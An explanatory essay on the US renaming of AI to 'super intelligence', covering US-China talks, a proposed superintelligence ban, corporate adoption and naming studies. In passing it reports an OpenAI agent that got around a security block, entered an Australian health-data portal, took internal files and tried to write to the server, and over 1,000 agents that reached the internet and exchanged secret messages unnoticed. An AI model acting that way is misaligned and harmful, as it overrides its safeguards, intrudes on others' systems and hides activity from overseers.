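A missed deadline would be a poor sign for the talks but would have little bearing on the name "super intelligence". Governments postpone meetings for many reasons, and these two had an obvious one in November, when the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centers that Chinese customers rent. The restrictions came on the 16th, three days before Trump and Xi met.

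### Whether the incident channel exists

Reports conflict on whether the channel is running yet. On CCTV's 5 October program, Kevin Rudd, the former Australian prime minister who heads the Asia Society, said he was glad the two countries had set up the channel and that, as he understood it, it was already running. Five weeks later, Sputnik reported that Bessent said the United States and China were still establishing it.

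Bessent is the better source, because he leads the American side of the talks and had good reason to announce a finished channel if he had one. Rudd also said that this was only his understanding. Both may be right if officials had begun to contact each other about AI before the formal arrangements were finished. For example, an American official might already know which Chinese official to call, even if the two governments had not settled what the call must include or how quickly the other side must reply.

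EconoTimes points out that public statements do not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Bessent spoke of prompt warnings about "serious" incidents, but such warnings help only if both governments agree on which incidents are serious.

CCTV's program describes a case from June 2026 in which a security measure blocked an OpenAI agent that was collecting Australian medical data. The agent got around the block, entered a data portal of the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, obtained internal files and tried to write to the server. OpenAI publicly apologized on 28 September, more than two months after the intrusion.

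If the portal had been Chinese, Beijing would have wanted a warning, but Washington could have sent one only after the company had detected the intrusion and reported it. Calling AI "super intelligence" would not have changed that. An operator in Beijing who received an "SI incident" alert would still need to know which system was involved, what it had done and whether anyone had stopped it.

### Kratsios's limit and the missing joint text

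Kratsios's limit on the talks, that they must not "drift toward global governance", fits the rest of American policy. Stan reports that the United States has also asked the G20, a group of large economies, not to govern AI. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump also opposed global regulation in Shenzhen, while Xi asked for the two countries to coordinate on safety.

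China wants nearly the opposite. On 16 November, Mao said that all parties should work together on both developing and governing AI. So the two governments disagree about the purpose of the talks, and this disagreement is likely to matter far more than the name. It also gives Chinese officials a reason to be wary of the name, since Trump introduced it in a speech against international control.

Kratsios's limit allows the incident channel, because a warning from one government to another is not global governance, any more than the Cold War hotline was. Bessent's plan to discuss how to assess advanced models before deployment comes closer to global governance. If Washington and Beijing agreed on the same tests, developers in other countries might feel they had to pass them too, and the tests would become much like an international standard. American officials could avoid this by comparing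 methods without writing down a common one.

A joint text could best show whether the two governments agree on the name, but a dialogue without common documents would never produce one. Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting mentions no joint text on AI. It does report that the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship of "strategic stability". That plan would provide the test if they publish it as one document and it covers AI.

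They may have a chance soon, because Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. An English text that China approved and that used "super intelligence" without qualification would be the best evidence so far that China accepts the name. It still would not prove that Xi agreed to the name in September, since China might have conceded it in December in exchange for something else.

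## What researchers, companies and the public made of the name

Within weeks of Trump's order, several technology executives were saying "super intelligence", at least in front of the president or their investors. Most Americans who had a preference still favored "artificial intelligence". Commentators complained that the new name was an exaggeration, obscured a real danger and served as advertising for an unpopular industry. These reactions help show the name's likely effect in the United States, but not whether Xi agreed to it, because none of these people appears to have reported hearing his answer.

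### The case for the name

By the day he signed the order, Trump had strengthened his complaint that "artificial" sounds fake. He said the old word made the technology sound like a hoax and the new one was "the exact opposite", according to *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding* (Lawler, 2026). Trump has a point about the best systems, since a model that proves a new theorem is doing something real, whatever it is called. But Lawler doubts that many people needed persuading. He writes that polls suggest most Americans already think AI is not a hoax, which is why it worries them.

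Supporters also hope the name will improve the public mood. Leaders in Washington and Silicon Valley fear that a backlash against AI and data centers will hold the technology back, Lawler reports, and "super intelligence" suggests its promise without the bad associations. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, has started calling data centers "super intelligence factories". This might help if people oppose data centers mostly because they dislike the term "AI", but not if they object to the electricity bills and noise, which a new name won't change.

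### Whether the name exaggerates

Amanda Caswell objects in Tom's Guide's *A few tech leaders are rebranding AI as 'superintelligence'* that calling something "super" doesn't make it so, and says people should expect evidence before they accept the new name. Guan Jianbin had made a similar complaint in China. Litt (2026) goes further in *Why Trump's Rebrand of Artificial Intelligence to Super Intelligent Matters*. He wants to move the language in the opposite direction from Trump, because he thinks it already puts far too much emphasis on intelligence and far too little on artifice.

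A supporter could reply that names don't have to be accurate. A supercomputer of the 1970s was much slower than a modern phone, and the word "supercomputer" does not seem to have misled anybody for long. "Super intelligence" might also become a plain label. This is a fair point about names in general, but it doesn't help Trump, who justified the change by calling the new name more accurate. The new name is inaccurate for simple AI such as spam filters, and there was little wrong with "artificial" if accuracy doesn't matter.

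### The loss of a word for a future danger

Tech Times UK immediately objected that the term already had another meaning. In Talking Points Memo's *Trump's Move to Rename Artificial Intelligence to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), the security scholar Jason Blazakis describes two schools of thought about superintelligence in that older sense. Optimists such as the investor Marc Andreessen expect great advances in science and prosperity. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, expect human extinction if people build such a machine before they know how to control it. Blazakis thinks Trump has entered this debate by choosing its central term.

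When "super intelligence" means AI in general, officials lose an easy way to say that one machine is different from the rest. If a company phoned the White House to warn that it was about to build superintelligence, an official who had learned the new vocabulary might think it meant ordinary AI.

One defense of the name is that the word was already losing its precision before Trump adopted it. Mark Zuckerberg had long used "superintelligence" in Meta's branding, as Lawler notes, and researchers can still write "artificial superintelligence" when they mean the dangerous kind. But a company's slogan does not set the wording for every federal agency. The name is also an odd choice for calming people down, because "superintelligence" suggests the end of the world to anyone who has read Yudkowsky and Soares.

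### A new name during calls for restraint

News outlets widely treated the order as public relations. Politico, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), described it as an attempt to rebrand AI while others were calling for limits on the technology. TechRadar, in the full headline of *Trump wants to rename Artificial Intelligence 'Super Intelligence'*, wrote that Trump's "real message" is that he doesn't want to regulate AI.

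In an AP-NORC poll, 64% of Americans said artificial intelligence is developing too fast (Bull, 2026). The name also drew criticism from outside Trump's usual opponents. In *No, It's Not "Super Intelligence"*, a column for the conservative Catholic magazine Crisis, Sammons (2026) writes that Trump's renamings are usually relatively harmless but thinks this one could do wide-ranging harm.

Trump was already complaining about the word "artificial" in July 2025, more than a year before the order, so the calls for restraint in September 2026 can't be his only reason for the new name. Still, the timing and Lawler's reporting make publicity a likely part of his motive, though a name chosen for publicity may also be a good one. Whether the name weakens support for regulation depends on how much names affect people's judgments.

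### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

A bill in Congress used "superintelligence" in its older sense just as Trump was giving AI nearly the same name. Sen. Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Rep. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September, before Trump adopted his term. They introduced it on 23 September, the day after his UN speech.

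Sanders and Casar cited an incident that worried them in their announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. They said that more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI had found their own way onto the internet and sent each other tens of thousands of secret messages, and that the company took nearly two weeks to notice.

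According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the bill defines a system as superintelligent if it either beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, set a lower bar, covering systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of domains or tasks, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. A model that was as good as a competent office worker at a broad range of tasks, and better at none, would have met the earlier definition but not the first part of the later one.

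The bill would also pause work on advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules. Stan reports that "advanced" means trained with at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A cluster of 25,000 chips that each sustained 400 trillion operations a second would reach that total in less than 12 days. A separate provision would ban any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic". According to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these characteristics include the capacity to deceive humans, modify its own functions and help people design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

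| System | "Super intelligence" to the administration? | "Superintelligence" in the bill? | Other limits in the bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter | Yes | No | None |
| Chess program that beats every human player | Yes | No | None |
| Current model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | Yes | Open to dispute | A pause, and a ban if it has a precursor trait |
| Machine that beats people in most domains | Yes | Yes | Already banned outright |

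A ban on everything the administration calls "super intelligence" would outlaw all four, but the bill's ban on superintelligence clearly covers only the last. According to Roll Call, Casar told journalists that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs.

Even careful coverage could mislead a hurried reader. Roll Call wrote that Trump would call AI "superintelligence", as one word, in the same article that described Sanders's proposed ban on "superintelligence". The article explained the usual meaning, but someone who stopped reading before that could easily conclude that Sanders wanted to ban all AI. The Associated Press, by contrast, used two words when quoting Sanders. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes him asking whether people really want "to develop a super intelligence"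 that could escape human control.

Cappelletti also quotes Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind software engineer speaking for himself, as welcoming a ban on superintelligence development. Six days later, the head of Google signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Superintelligence" means different things in the ban and the accord, so these two facts don't show that Scholz and his employer disagree about regulation, though they may well.

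The name would cause more difficulty for federal officials than for journalists. The sponsors' summary defines artificial superintelligence as "an artificial intelligence system" with certain abilities. An official who paraphrased this in a new memo and followed Trump's order would have to write that superintelligence is a super intelligence system that outperforms people. Sanders has also urged Trump to work with Xi on a ban, Roll Call reports. If the two governments took that up in the SI Dialogue, the American delegation would be discussing a ban on superintelligence in talks named after super intelligence, which sounds the same when spoken.

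The name probably wouldn't confuse courts, because judges apply the definition in a statute, and a prosecutor seeking a prison sentence of up to 20 years would have to prove that the system met it. Public debate is more vulnerable, because critics have a serious argument that a ban on superintelligence would cover today's AI, and it sounds just like confusion over the name. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) points out that the bill defines a precursor as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, and any one is enough for a ban. The first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and the sponsors themselves have said that today's models can automate research.

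That is a fairly strong reading of the bill's text, but a voter who hears that "the superintelligence ban would outlaw today's AI" can't tell whether the speaker has studied the list of precursors or mixed up two names.

Casar has since argued for a narrower bill against recursive self-improvement (RSI), which means AI that repeatedly designs and builds better AI. "Ban RSI," he wrote in November. Banning a specific activity should cause less confusion than banning something that shares its name with a whole field, although Reason notes that the original bill uses the phrase once and never defines it. The abbreviation also contains "SI," the administration's name for all AI. The original bill is unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, so for now the confusion affects readers more than lawyers.

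### Companies and news organizations

Huang led the executives in adopting the name, using it repeatedly in a panel discussion at the White House. After slipping back into "AI" once, he promised, "I am going to get good at this." Lawler reports that Elon Musk also corrected himself there, while some other executives kept saying "AI". Musk and Zuckerberg later used the new term in place of "AI" on their companies' third-quarter earnings calls, according to a CNBC report that Tom's Guide cites.

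Written use is less certain. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Microsoft, Meta, and IBM swap "AI" for "SI"* (2026) relays a Yahoo Finance post that all three companies made the change in their October earnings releases. The site calls the shift coordinated, but the timing isn't evidence of that, because large companies tend to publish their quarterly results at about the same time. Meta is also a doubtful case because it was using "superintelligence" for its own purposes long before Trump did.

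WIRED, as summarized in *Media Monitor*, complained that billionaires who had talked obsessively about AI for years meekly accepted the name, and that their silence let Trump claim their blessing. Company representatives would not comment on the record, Lawler reports, but some told him that their firms generally supported the name and planned to use it with the president and federal agencies. Others did not expect it to catch on anywhere else. One source compared it to the "Gulf of America", which many oil executives adopted. The companies' support looks like courtesy toward a powerful customer and regulator, and is little evidence of what the executives think the technology should be called.

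News organizations have mostly kept "AI" in their own sentences, and Trump has complained about Fox News as well as The Wall Street Journal. Fox is usually friendly to him, so dislike of Trump can't fully explain the choice. The Associated Press faced a similar choice in January 2025, when it kept "Gulf of Mexico", while acknowledging Trump's name for it, because other countries did not have to recognize the change. It accepted "Mount McKinley" because the mountain lies entirely within the United States. By this reasoning, AI is much more like the gulf than the mountain.

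Keeping an old name can bring retaliation from the White House, which began shutting AP reporters out of some events in February 2025 because the AP kept using "Gulf of Mexico" after Trump renamed it the "Gulf of America." In an October 2026 post quoted in Talking Points Memo, Trump wrote that people who refused to say "super intelligence" would be "THE ENEMY!"

Researchers also have a practical reason to keep the term "artificial intelligence". WIRED found about 7.4 million results for it on Google Scholar, a search engine for academic work. A student who searched only for "super intelligence" would miss nearly all of them and would mostly find papers on other subjects.

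### What polls and experiments can show

YouGov polled Americans about the name in the week Trump signed the order. Lawler reports that 53% considered "artificial intelligence" the better term and 9% preferred "super intelligence", which leaves 38% who chose neither. Trump's own poll on Truth Social, in which "super" beat "superior", does not contradict this result, because his followers chose to take part and "artificial" was not an option.

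Two months later, CNN's Harry Enten found that "artificial intelligence" still led "super intelligence" in Google searches in all 50 states, according to EconoTimes' *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' Push Trails 'Artificial Intelligence' Searches* (2026). This is weak evidence of which name people prefer, because people search for the words they already know, but it does show that the order had not changed everyday habits.

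To find out whether a name changes people's opinion of a technology, researchers need an experiment in which different people read the same description with a different label, because a poll about which name people like can't show this. Markus Langer and colleagues ran two such studies, with 397 and 622 participants, for a 2022 paper, "Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!", on systems that make or support decisions. Changing only the term affected how people saw a system's properties, such as its complexity, and how they evaluated it, including how much they trusted it.

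A later set of experiments is closer to the supporters' argument. Mesut Cicek, Dogan Gursoy and Lu Lu (2024) showed American adults product descriptions that either mentioned "artificial intelligence" or did not. In one case, the descriptions were of a television and were otherwise identical. People who saw the term were less willing to buy, apparently because it lowered their emotional trust in the product, and the effect was larger for risky purchases. The term probably does put some people off, but it doesn't follow that "super intelligence" would attract them, since the new name may not reassure buyers who are nervous about the technology.

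Political names can also affect the parties differently. Jonathon Schuldt, Sara Konrath and Norbert Schwarz (2011) asked 2,267 Americans whether they thought a long-term trend in the world's temperature had been happening. Some were asked about "global warming" and told that the temperature may have been going up, while others were asked about "climate change" and told only that it may have been changing. Among Republicans, 44% thought "global warming" was real and 60% thought "climate change" was. Among Democrats, the figures were about 87% and 86%. It is easier to accept that temperatures have changed than that they have risen, so the name may not explain the whole Republican gap. "Super intelligence" could plausibly divide the parties in a similar way, because the name is well known to be Trump's and polling that Enten cited put approval of his handling of AI at 30%.

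None of these experiments tested "super intelligence", and they are even weaker evidence of its effect in China, where 超级智能 has different associations. A pollster could easily measure the effect in the United States by repeating the AP-NORC question, asking half the sample whether AI is developing too fast and the other half whether super intelligence is. With 1,000 people in each half, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about four percentage points. If the new name changed only Republicans' answers, it would probably be working mainly as a sign of loyalty to Trump.
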